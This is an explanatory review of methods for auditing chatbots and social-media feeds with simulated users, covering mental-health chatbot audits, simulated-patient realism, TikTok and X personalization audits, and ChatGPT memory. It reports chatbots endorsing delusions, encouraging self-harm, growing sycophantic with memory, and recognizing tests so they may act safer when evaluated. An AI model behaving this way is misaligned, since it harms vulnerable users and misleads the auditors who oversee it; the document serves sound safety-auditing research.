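The judge scored how concerning each chatbot's behavior was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They were also higher when users glorified their condition, relied on the chatbot emotionally or wanted support for something risky than when they sought reassurance. The effects of condition and behavior interacted. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually got fairly safe replies, but the replies were less safe when they became dependent on the chatbot or asked for help with their rituals.

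Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Since a Claude model had played the user and other Claude models had done the scoring, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the original audit, but the other chatbots might also have scored higher with GPT-5 in both roles.

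Risk grew over the conversation, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some became concerning almost immediately, and some worsened and then recovered. The researchers had ended some conversations at the first clear failure, which could have distorted these patterns, so they continued those conversations to ten turns. This raised the average score by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations kept their original pattern.

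The control conversations with the simulated healthy adult scored significantly lower, and the researchers conclude that the risks were specific to users with a mental-health vulnerability. But the instructions for the two groups differ in more than health, as these examples show.

| Intent | Vulnerable user | Healthy control |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a risky action | Considers confronting imagined persecutors (psychosis) | Considers quitting a job or overspending |
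| Reassurance and avoidance | Skips therapy and avoids people (depression) | Puts off a difficult email |
| Minimizing a problem | Dismisses clinicians' concerns about possible mania | Dismisses a week of poor sleep |

The researchers deliberately kept illness and crisis out of the control scenarios, so the stakes vary along with the user's vulnerability. For example, "You know yourself best" is fairly good advice for someone who slept badly but poor, even dangerous, advice for someone who may be manic. The control does show that the chatbots didn't behave badly with everyone. A stricter control would have a healthy adult ask about the same act, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. For some profiles no such control exists because the request is itself a symptom, as with the person who wants to confront imagined persecutors.

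### Why plausible messages may still be unrealistic

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors whether they could imagine a real person sending the simulated users' messages to a chatbot. The doctors made 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, with an average of 4.15 out of 5. They gave 44% of the messages the top rating, "Reads as genuine", and called 1% clearly artificial.

This is good evidence that the messages were not absurd. But the doctors saw one message at a time, knew that a language model had written it, and had no real messages for comparison. Most didn't disclose their specialty, and those who did were mainly family doctors and general physicians. The doctors may know how patients talk in a consulting room without knowing what they type to a chatbot.

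Rating messages one at a time also can't show whether a group of simulated users is realistic. If an auditor simulates a hundred depressed people who are all articulate, candid and equally tired, each one may be believable, but no real group of a hundred depressed people is that uniform.

*The Average Patient* (2026) found this kind of uniformity in simulated psychiatric patients. The researchers gave 17 language models a one-line persona stating how severe the patient's depression was, then had them fill in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms. They compared the models' answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Among those with fairly high totals, 47% to 62% of the real people reported all of the first eight symptoms, while the models did so at least 99% of the time. Across several questionnaires, the simulated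 patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents. Models playing a mildly depressed person also came out sicker than intended, with a median total in the moderate range.

An auditor who describes a user only as depressed may keep testing the same typical patient. Running the same profile several times shows how much the chatbot's behavior varies but adds little variety among the users. A chatbot might handle the typical patient well but fail with someone who sleeps normally, goes to work and feels that life is pointless.

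People seem to be better than models at imitating someone in distress. *The Average Patient* includes data from an experiment in which uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about trauma, they denied having symptoms about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The highest ratio for any model was 0.37. This is limited support for using human testers, because only 39 students were pretending and filling in a questionnaire is much easier than holding a conversation. It also doesn't show that adults can imitate children. The paper's more practical result is that giving models a real person's symptom profile restored half to two-thirds of the variation in their interviews.

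### How simulated users differ in conversation

Adding detail to a persona does not always help. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, 62 of them about mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators built by prompting general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans than the real users did.

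Half of these simulators were told only that they were "a human user", while the others were given a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. For all three models tested, the tailored persona made the personal disclosures less realistic. With GPT-5.2, the mismatch with real users rose from 58 to 91.5, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. The models apparently tended to announce their personas. If this also happens in safety audits, a model told to play a depressed 14-year-old may state its age and depression early and clearly, which gives the chatbot a better chance to respond safely than a child who mentions neither would.

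Simulated users are also more cooperative than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same airline and shopping problems to an automated customer-service agent. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, seldom seemed genuinely unsure, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. The agent solved more problems for them than for the people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The researchers paid the people to play customers, so simulators could differ even more from customers with real problems.

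One remedy is to train a model on real users' messages, but the two studies disagree about how well this works. Liu and colleagues found that UserLM, a model trained on real chat logs, was generally the closest to real users, although some of their test conversations came from the same collection of logs. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM scored only 62.0. A simulator that imitates one group of users well may do badly with another, and neither study tested how well UserLM imitates children or people in crisis.

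Simulated patients with depression can also cheer up too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated patients designed for training counselors. They started to move on from their problems at around the third turn, and their mood was brightening by about the fourth. In the human conversations, more than 40% of patients were still going over the same problems throughout the first 16 turns. The human patients were crowd workers and actors, because privacy rules make real therapy transcripts hard to get. Even so, a simulated user who cheers up this quickly would be a poor test for harm that builds up slowly.

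### Asking for help and trying to cause a failure

Most of these flaws make a chatbot look safer than it is, because a simulated user who explains everything, accepts advice and soon feels better gives the chatbot few chances to go wrong. The instructions in SIM-VAIL have the opposite effect, because the simulated user is told to look for a failure. A depressed person who asks whether it's all right to skip therapy this week might accept a gentle "probably not", but the simulated user has a reason to ask again.

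Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how the user's wording affects a chatbot's replies. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or higher and rewrote the user message just before it, keeping the person's voice and situation but putting less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's new reply was significantly less concerning than the original. Some of the rise in risk over a conversation may therefore come from the simulated user's persistence. The chatbot's own replies also contributed. When the researchers replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were also safer for at least five turns.

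Real users can be persistent too. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask for the same reassurance many times, and a person in a manic state may argue with every objection. But nobody knows how many real users do this. An auditor also can't assume that an overly cooperative style and an adversarial goal cancel out, because the two errors have opposite directions but unknown sizes, as with Twitter bots that follow too few accounts and scroll too briefly.

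The researchers interpret their results as a "risk floor", since 30 profiles can't cover every way that mental illness appears. This is reasonable for the range of failures, because real users will presumably find some that the simulations missed. It is less convincing for the failure rate, since a determined tester could produce more failures per conversation than ordinary patients do. An auditor could measure this effect by running each profile twice, once with instructions to look for failures and once with instructions only to seek help.

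### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Donated logs show how people in these situations really write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who, they or their families said, had suffered psychological harm. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

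Some of the failures found in simulated tests also appear in the logs of real users' conversations. The chatbots endorsed delusions, claimed to have feelings and encouraged users to see them as companions. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of those messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. These percentages come from the conversations of people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so they don't apply to users in general.

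The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven exchanges, which is within SIM-VAIL's ten-turn limit. A few conversations were so long that the average was about 82 messages, and the participants had about 250 conversations each. A ten-turn simulation is therefore a fair imitation of one ordinary session, but it omits the history these users brought to each session.

The real users also showed delusional thinking in only 15.5% of their messages, whereas a simulated user with psychosis has instructions to steer the whole conversation toward it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s TikTok bot that lingered on sad videos had a similar problem. Some of the behavior in the logs would be hard for a persona writer to invent. Participants made up rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's personality, and carried them from one conversation to the next. One participant began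 by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

Auditors can also reuse real users' words. Science News describes a study by Harini Suresh of Brown University and colleagues, who used old transcripts of people's chats with chatbots to converse with language models again. The wording is authentic, but the messages fit less well as the conversation continues, because people wrote the later messages in response to different replies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues didn't have this problem when they replayed YouTube histories.

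Auditors have much less material for imitating children. Only four of the 19 participants in the study by Moore and colleagues gave their ages, all between 30 and 55. The researchers also had no diagnoses and no comparison group of unharmed users, and at least four-fifths of the chats were with one model, GPT-4o. An auditor could use these chat logs to make a simulated adult with delusions more realistic, but would have little basis for using them to simulate a 13-year-old.

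### When the chatbot recognizes the test

A platform that detects a bot may block it or stop personalizing its feed, and an audit that continues anyway describes a product that no real user sees. The equivalent problem for chatbots is test awareness. A model that detects that it is being evaluated might answer more carefully than it would answer a real child or a person in real distress.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognized the audit. The judge looked for signs such as a remark that the conversation was role-play or an evaluation, so a chatbot that recognized the audit without showing it in the transcript would have counted as unaware.

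The nine chatbots also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models show more signs of recognizing tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, a safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, describes more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published replays of a cybersecurity test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, better at recognizing tests, or both.

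The same ambiguity could affect an audit of how chatbots treat users in distress, though neither document concerns such users. A new chatbot might get a nearly perfect score, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in SIM-VAIL. If it detected that the user was simulated, the score reflects how it treats testers, and it may treat real users worse. Comparisons between chatbots also become unreliable, because one may detect tests more often than another.

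Control conversations only partly solve this problem, because the chatbot may recognize one kind of simulated user more often than the other. A simulated user who keeps returning to a psychiatric theme probably looks more like a test than one who is putting off an email. If the chatbot is more careful than usual only with the first user, the comparison will understate the risk to vulnerable people.

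Realistic writing matters even when an auditor only wants to know whether a failure is possible. If messages are long and tidy and state a diagnosis immediately, the chatbot might detect the test and behave differently, so the auditor would miss failures that real users encounter. Human testers and replayed messages from real users would remove some of these clues. Auditors can also report how often a chatbot mentions being tested and compare its scores in those conversations with the rest, although this would miss cases where it detects a test without saying so.

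## How do feed auditors separate personalization from chance and from the bot's own behaviour?

Suppose an auditor opens two TikTok accounts, one with a declared age of 13 and one with a declared age of 40, and finds fewer harmful videos in the 13-year-old's feed. TikTok may have responded to the declared age. But identical accounts also get different videos, so the difference may be due to chance. And if the younger account watched cartoons while the older one watched the news, TikTok may have responded to that behaviour instead. Making the accounts more lifelike doesn't identify the cause and can make it harder to identify, because realistic teenage and adult accounts behave differently in many ways at once.

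### Using identical accounts to measure chance

Feed auditors took their methods for handling chance from research on search engines and online advertising. *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (Guha, Cheng and Francis, 2010) proposed ways to measure ad networks reliably despite a lot of random variation. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues used some of these methods to study Google in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which they first published in 2013 and later extended to Bing.

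Search results vary for many of the same reasons that feeds do, such as updates and company experiments. Hannák and colleagues also found that one Google search could affect the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so they left 11 minutes between searches. They also had every account in an experiment run the same search at the same time, normally from neighboring internet addresses.

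These precautions reduce chance differences but don't remove them, so the researchers measured what was left. To test whether Google used a person's declared gender, they created one male account, two female accounts and one account with the gender "other". The two female accounts were identical and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The size of that difference is called the noise floor. A difference between the male and female accounts counts as personalization only if it is larger than the noise floor.

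They used the same idea to measure how much personalization real people received. They paid 200 Google users to run 80 searches each through the researchers' server. For every search, two new accounts with almost no history ran the same query at the same time, and the difference between their results set the noise floor. The real users' results differed from the new accounts' more often than that, and the excess came to 11.7% of results. In a smaller test with 100 Bing users, it was 15.8%.

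Hannák and colleagues then used fake accounts to look for the cause. Declared ages from 15 to 65 made no measurable difference on either search engine, and neither did gender or a month of searching and clicking like a particular demographic group. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. They note that they can't rule out other personalization, because they tested a limited set of searches and traits.

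A duplicate account measures variation that can affect either copy, but it can't reveal a confound that affects one whole group and not the other. During the study, nine of the 22 machines that the researchers had rented from an Amazon data center in Virginia received links to British websites, probably because Google had the wrong location for them. If the researchers had run the male accounts from those nine machines and both female accounts from the others, they would have seen a large gender effect that didn't exist, even though the two female accounts agreed with each other. The auditor has to prevent such confounds by giving every group the same conditions or by assigning machines at random.

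### Noise on TikTok

Google's results were fairly easy to measure because they were stable. In one test, two identical browsers received almost exactly the same links, though sometimes in a different order. A change of location typically altered one result on the page, which was enough to detect.

TikTok's feed varies far more. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* reports 11 control scenarios in which both accounts in a pair only scrolled. On average, between 66% and 70% of the posts differed. An auditor without these controls might find that two-thirds of the posts differ between a teenager's feed and an adult's, and mistake that chance variation for strong personalization.

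The researchers therefore looked for divergence beyond this level. In each test, one account followed creators, liked posts or watched some videos for longer, while its twin scrolled past the same number of posts at the same pace. Following creators had the strongest effect. Liking posts at random had less effect than liking posts that matched a set of interests, presumably because random likes don't show a consistent preference that TikTok could match.

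The difference between two feeds can be a poor measure of personalization. In one TikTok audit, some accounts watched 25% of certain videos and others watched 75%. Unexpectedly, the feeds of the accounts that watched less diverged faster from their twins' feeds. But the feeds of the accounts that watched more became more uniform, judging by the posts' hashtags, as one would expect if TikTok had identified an interest. The researchers offer several explanations for the mismatch, including chance. An auditor concerned about harmful videos would do better to count them than to measure how much feeds differ.

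A single control pair gives only one estimate of the noise, which may be unusually high or low. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran a scenario that varied nothing, and also repeated the audit after a short time to check that randomness would not overturn its conclusions.

### Separating a signal from behavior

Duplicate accounts don't help if the teenage account and the adult account follow different scripts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the audit of X that used GPT-4o to control its accounts, defines what an auditor should measure instead:

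Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

S is a signal about the user that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of that signal, such as 40 and 14. π is the account's policy, the rule for how the account reacts to each item. Y is the outcome, such as the share of harmful videos in the feed. E is the expected value, or the average over many runs, and the vertical bar means "given that". So Δπ is how much the average outcome changes when the auditor changes the signal and keeps the policy the same.

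Many audits instead measure E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀], where the bot's policy π changes along with the signal S. This difference combines the platform's response to who the user is with its response to what the user does, though the researchers don't consider the comparison invalid.

An invented example shows how much a bot's script can affect the results. An auditor runs a script written for a typical teenager on two accounts. The account with a teenager's declared age gets 12% harmful videos, and the one with an adult's declared age gets 18%. The auditor then runs a script written for a typical adult on another account with an adult's declared age, and that account gets 30%.

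| | Declared age: teenager | Declared age: adult |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager's script | 12% | 18% |
| Adult's script | Not tested | 30% |

With the same script, the gap between the ages is 18 − 12 = 6 percentage points. With different scripts, it is 30 − 12 = 18 points. The declared age explains 6 of those 18 points, and the other 12 come from the accounts' scripted behavior. An auditor who ran only the accounts with different scripts might praise the platform for protecting teenagers when most of the difference came from the auditor's own scripts.

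The empty cell, a teenage account with the adult's script, also matters because the effect of the declared age may depend on the script. If that account got 24%, the age would account for 6 points under either script. If it got 14%, the age would account for 16 points under the adult's script, because the platform would be blocking most of what that behavior normally attracts. The split of 6 and 12 is correct for the teenager's script but may not hold for the adult's, which is why the formula has π as a subscript. To find out whether safeguards still work when a child behaves in a risky way, the auditor has to test this fourth combination.

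The gap could also be due to chance. If each account saw 200 videos, 12% and 18% are 24 and 36 harmful videos. Even if every video were an independent draw with the same odds for both accounts, a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time. Videos in a real feed aren't independent, because one early video can influence many later ones. The auditor would need several copies of each account before concluding much from the 6-point gap.

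Which gap to report depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether a platform acts on a declared age needs the 6-point gap. The total gap is more useful to a parent who wants to know what teenagers see, provided that the scripts resemble real teenagers and adults.

### Declared age on TikTok

Audits of declared age have produced conflicting results. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports minimal differences between what youth and adult accounts saw. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) compared accounts with declared ages of 13 and 18 and found that the younger accounts encountered harmful videos more often. But for passive scrolling on TikTok, it used only one account of each age. Without a second 13-year-old account, that comparison can't separate the effect of age from differences that would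 have appeared between any two accounts.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used three accounts for each combination of declared age (13, 16, 19 or 40) and country (France, Italy or Sweden). In the passive part of the audit, every account ran the same scrolling script and waited at most a second between scrolls, so its behavior gave TikTok very little information. The comparison between ages is therefore close to the one in the formula.

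In France, about 23% of the videos were harmful at every age. In Sweden the share rose from 24% at age 13 to 38% at age 19, and in Italy from 28% to 49%. The researchers had a language model label only about 150 passive-feed videos for each combination of country and age. TikTok might protect younger users in some countries and not in others, but the samples are too small to be sure. The Swedish gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the videos were independent, but with only three accounts in each group, one unusual feed could produce a good part of it.

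Saffari and Pierri also had accounts search for terms related to harmful content. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, and the age differences in France and Sweden flattened. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the harmful share returned to about its earlier level. Search results and feeds are different parts of TikTok, so this isn't a clean test of how behavior affects the feed, but it suggests that an auditor who let only the adult accounts search would find a large "age" effect that came mostly from the searching.

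### Effects that cancel out

In the audit of X, each persona had a baseline group of accounts and three other groups that differed from it only in apparent age, gender or location. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts but ran 826, because many failed verification during creation. With about 15 accounts in each group, they could see how much identical accounts varied instead of relying on one pair.

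They also checked that the groups had behaved alike. In each of the four groups, the accounts interacted with 62.5% to 63.7% of posts by liking the post, following its author or opening its replies. The groups also stayed active for about the same number of days, so X had not removed noticeably more accounts from one group than from another.

The researchers measured how much more of a certain kind of post the For You feed contained than the Following feed. They did this for six kinds, including toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. Testing each kind against three signals made 18 tests across all personas together, and two gave p-values below the usual 5% threshold. An older declared age increased the gap in toxic posts between the feeds by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap in polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Even if X ignored all three signals, chance would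 produce about one such result in 18 tests. Neither result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Averages near zero can hide opposite effects on different users, so the researchers also estimated the effects separately for each of the 14 personas, which gave 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 estimates. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 12 or 13 expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of post, the researchers also tested all the persona effects together and could reject the hypothesis that they were all zero.

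This is reasonable evidence that X responded to the signals for some personas, but much weaker evidence about which ones, because about half of the 26 results could be due to chance and there is no way to tell which. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. The individual results would be much more convincing if a second run found effects in the same direction for the same personas.

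A null result can also mean that the signal never reached the platform. X receives a birth date when someone registers, but the researchers could convey gender only through the account's display name and location only through its internet address. If X doesn't guess gender from names, the audit couldn't detect whether it treats men and women differently. For one persona, the original and changed locations were both in California. Since the researchers assigned internet addresses by state, X probably received no new information.

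If a platform showed more harmful material to a small group of vulnerable users and slightly less to everyone else, an audit that pooled all users could report no effect. Effects can also be limited to certain content. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which compared accounts trained on partisan channels, found personalized comments on specific videos but not across the platform. Testing every possible subgroup would produce more false alarms, so it is safer to decide beforehand which groups matter and run enough accounts for each.

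### Copying an account's history

The accounts on X all started new, but some questions are about users who already have a history. For example, an auditor may want to know whether someone who has watched cooking videos for weeks can get rid of them more effectively by skipping them or by pressing "Not Interested". Testing this would require two people with the same history, and no two people have the same history. To approximate this on YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had several bots watch the same videos before their behavior diverged.

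In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct method for TikTok, which they call cloning. They recorded which videos an account had watched or skipped in its For You feed, then sent TikTok the same record on behalf of a new account, which didn't have to watch anything. The method copies only this feed history, not searches or videos watched from search results. The new account may still receive different videos because TikTok's choices are partly random.

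To check that cloning worked, the researchers had an account watch cooking videos, cloned it four times, and set up three blank accounts. They collected the next 200 videos TikTok would have shown each of the eight accounts, without registering any as watched or skipped, since that would have changed the feeds. The clones got far more cooking videos than the blank accounts, and their shares of cooking videos did not differ significantly from the original's or from one another's.

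The blank accounts were important to this check because cooking is popular on TikTok, and the original and its clones might have received similar numbers of cooking videos even if the copying had failed. The check is worse at detecting small errors. If 30% of the videos were about cooking, for example, the researchers' 99% confidence interval for 200 videos would extend about eight percentage points in either direction, so a clone could be somewhat less personalized than the original without anyone noticing.

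The researchers then made six clones of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking.

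The clones that kept watching provide the baseline for measuring the effect of skipping. In an earlier phase of the study, an account trained on cooking had received 44.5% cooking videos. An auditor who compared the 16% after skipping with that figure would have attributed a fall of 28.5 points to skipping. The fall was 14.5 points relative to the clones that kept watching, which had the same history and ran at the same time.

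These percentages come from one topic and two accounts per condition. The researchers then ran five larger experiments for each of three topics, and the results varied. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their clones continued to reject it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that went back then received significantly more videos on the topic than its clone.

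| Topic | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button usually worked better than skipping, and its effect was less likely to disappear when the account showed interest again. But the statistical test may overstate the certainty of these comparisons. When two clones had received the same treatment, the researchers pooled their videos and treated each video as an independent draw. They could instead have used the difference between those clones to estimate how much feeds vary by chance. The relapse results compared only one account on each side, so some apparent relapses may have occurred because the two feeds drifted apart by chance.

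Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts rejected every video the software recognized as on the topic, hundreds in a row, and never developed a new interest to replace the old one. Some TikTok users say that the button doesn't work, and the researchers think they may be right about their own experience, because a statistically significant reduction can still be smaller than a person wants.

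### What fixed behavior leaves out

An account with a fixed policy can still act differently depending on the posts it is shown. If X shows the older-looking copy of a persona more angry posts, GPT-4o has more angry posts to like, and X may respond by showing still more of them. The formula includes this feedback in the effect of age, which is reasonable because the change in age started it.

The audit leaves out how users change in response to what they see. GPT-4o judged each post separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so what it had already seen could not affect its reactions. A 14-year-old who gets a few weight-loss videos may start to worry about her weight and linger on them, while another may find them upsetting and close the app. The 6-point gap in the invented example could therefore grow or shrink with real users, and the audit can't show which.

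People also adjust their behavior to what they believe about the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told some participants that the software learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second, although nothing participants did affected the songs they got during the experiment. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved similarly on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

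Three of the researchers on this study later worked on the audit of X, which assumes a fixed policy. The two studies are compatible, because an experiment can hold fixed something that varies in real life. But because the policy varies in real life, an auditor can't take π from records of people's behaviour under one algorithm and assume they would behave the same way under another.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, warns that platforms adjust to users over time and that new accounts with only one interest may not show how the system treats real adolescents. A user's declared age might greatly affect what they see on the first day, when the platform has little other data about them, but hardly affect it a year later.

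Auditors of chatbots can measure a noise floor by running an identical conversation several times, but they will find it harder to separate signal from behavior. On TikTok, an auditor can change the age declared in an account's profile without changing how the account scrolls. In a new chat with no stored information about the user, the messages serve as both signal and behavior. An auditor can change the signal separately only when the chatbot has another source of information about the user, such as a declared age or a memory of earlier chats. The healthy control in the Weilnhammer study also made different requests, so that comparison is more like the 12% and 30% in the invented example than the 12% and 18%.

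It also matters more in a chatbot audit than in a feed audit that simulated users don't change as real users do, because that change is part of the harm the auditor is trying to measure. A simulated user with psychosis can respond to each reply, but its instructions stay the same throughout the conversation. A real person whose delusion the chatbot has endorsed may come back the next day more convinced and ask for more.

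## What changes when a chatbot remembers its user or infers their age?

Most large chatbots now have information about the user from outside the current chat. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and its maker, OpenAI, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Two people who type the same words can therefore get different replies. To test the effect of this information separately from the messages, auditors need to know what the product has stored, but companies reveal only part of it.

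### What ChatGPT can know and what an auditor can see

| Source of information | What an auditor can set | What an auditor can see | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The user's messages | The replies | Hidden instructions and safety checks |
| Saved memories | What to save or delete | The saved items | Which replies they affect |
| Past chats | Their content, and whether ChatGPT may use them | A summary, and the sources for some replies | What else ChatGPT remembers |
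| Profile settings | All of them | All of them | How strongly they affect a reply |
| Declared age | The birth date at sign-up | The account's age category | How replies differ for that category |
| Inferred age | Only the behavior that feeds the estimate | The account's age category | Which signals decided it |

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details users ask ChatGPT to remember from information it picks up from past chats. Users can turn on saved memories alone, both kinds of memory, or neither, so an auditor can run the same conversation under each setting.

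Memory makes it harder to return a used account to its original state. OpenAI warns in its memory FAQ that deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it, and that the same information may survive in archived chats, files or connected apps. An auditor who plays a suicidal teenager, deletes the chats and then plays a healthy one may still be using an account with traces of the first persona. It is safer to create a new account for each persona.

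ChatGPT's "temporary chats" aren't a clean baseline either. They never add to the memory but can still use it, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory 2026* (2026), a guide checked against OpenAI's help pages in September.

Memory features also change quickly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. A 2025 audit of ChatGPT's memory would therefore have tested a weaker version.

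Some chatbots can draw on data from outside the chat. Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. An auditor's new account has none of this data unless the auditor spends time searching and posting as the user they are simulating.

### When a different model answers

A user who seems distressed may get a reply from a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through the context, even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month, in a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described tests in which the switch was temporary, worked message by message and applied to sensitive and emotional topics in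 general. These descriptions are more than a year old, so an auditor should check whether they still hold.

If a distressed persona and its healthy control get different replies, the replies may have come from two different models. The difference would still be a valid finding about ChatGPT, since real users would experience it too, but it might not describe how any single model responds to distressed people.

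Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but that may not help an auditor much. If the system chooses a model for each message, a neutral question about models might go to the default model even if another model wrote the previous reply. A person in distress would also be unlikely to ask.

### How much answers differ between real users

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares real users' chats with stateless queries, which carry no history or information about the user. In the United States, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and moral judgment. For the stateless queries, the researchers sent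 the same prompts to the same models through the API.

When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the stateless replies and Patagonia in 91%. In the users' own sessions, the figures were 35% and 37%. The replies users received also varied more on every other recommendation question. On one medical question, the replies to users included all four possible answers.

Memory may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues compared their users with the API instead of with new accounts on the same website, so other differences between the API and the website may have contributed. Hannák and colleagues, by contrast, ran two new accounts alongside every real user when they measured personalization on Google. The study by Wang and colleagues shows that results from a stateless test can differ greatly from what users see. Because its prompts didn't test safety,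 it doesn't show that vulnerable users get worse replies than the test suggests.

The researchers also tried to imitate personalization by simulating users in three ways. They gave the model a random conversation from a public collection of chat logs, the logged conversation most relevant to the question, or a written profile of the user. The profile came closest to matching the variety in the replies real users received, but tended to produce more. On the medical question, only the profile produced a similar range of answers, though more of them were correct than in the real sessions.

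Simulated user profiles could produce as many different answers as real users get, even if individual profiles don't get the answers that comparable real people would. The researchers think profiles are promising if auditors can make them representative of actual users.

In a larger test of 514 knowledge questions, the researchers gave ten simulated users different random histories. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one of these users an answer that had not appeared in any of ten stateless runs. An auditor who repeats a stateless conversation many times will learn how much the replies vary by chance, but may never see some of the replies that users with a history get.

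### Memory and sycophancy

For vulnerable users, a more serious concern is that memory could make a chatbot more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use GPT 4.1 Mini on the researchers' website for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave this history, in different forms, to five models and asked them for advice on personal conflicts. An LLM judge checked whether each reply indicated that the user had done anything wrong. The test came from earlier research on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly.

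A short memory profile of the student increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had the student's actual conversations, but the profile had no significant effect on it. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed how agreeable GPT 5.1 was.

Some of this may come from having any earlier conversation. Synthetic chats unrelated to the student made Gemini 9% more agreeable and Llama 15% more agreeable. An auditor who compares a long history with an empty one should therefore add a control with an equally long but irrelevant history.

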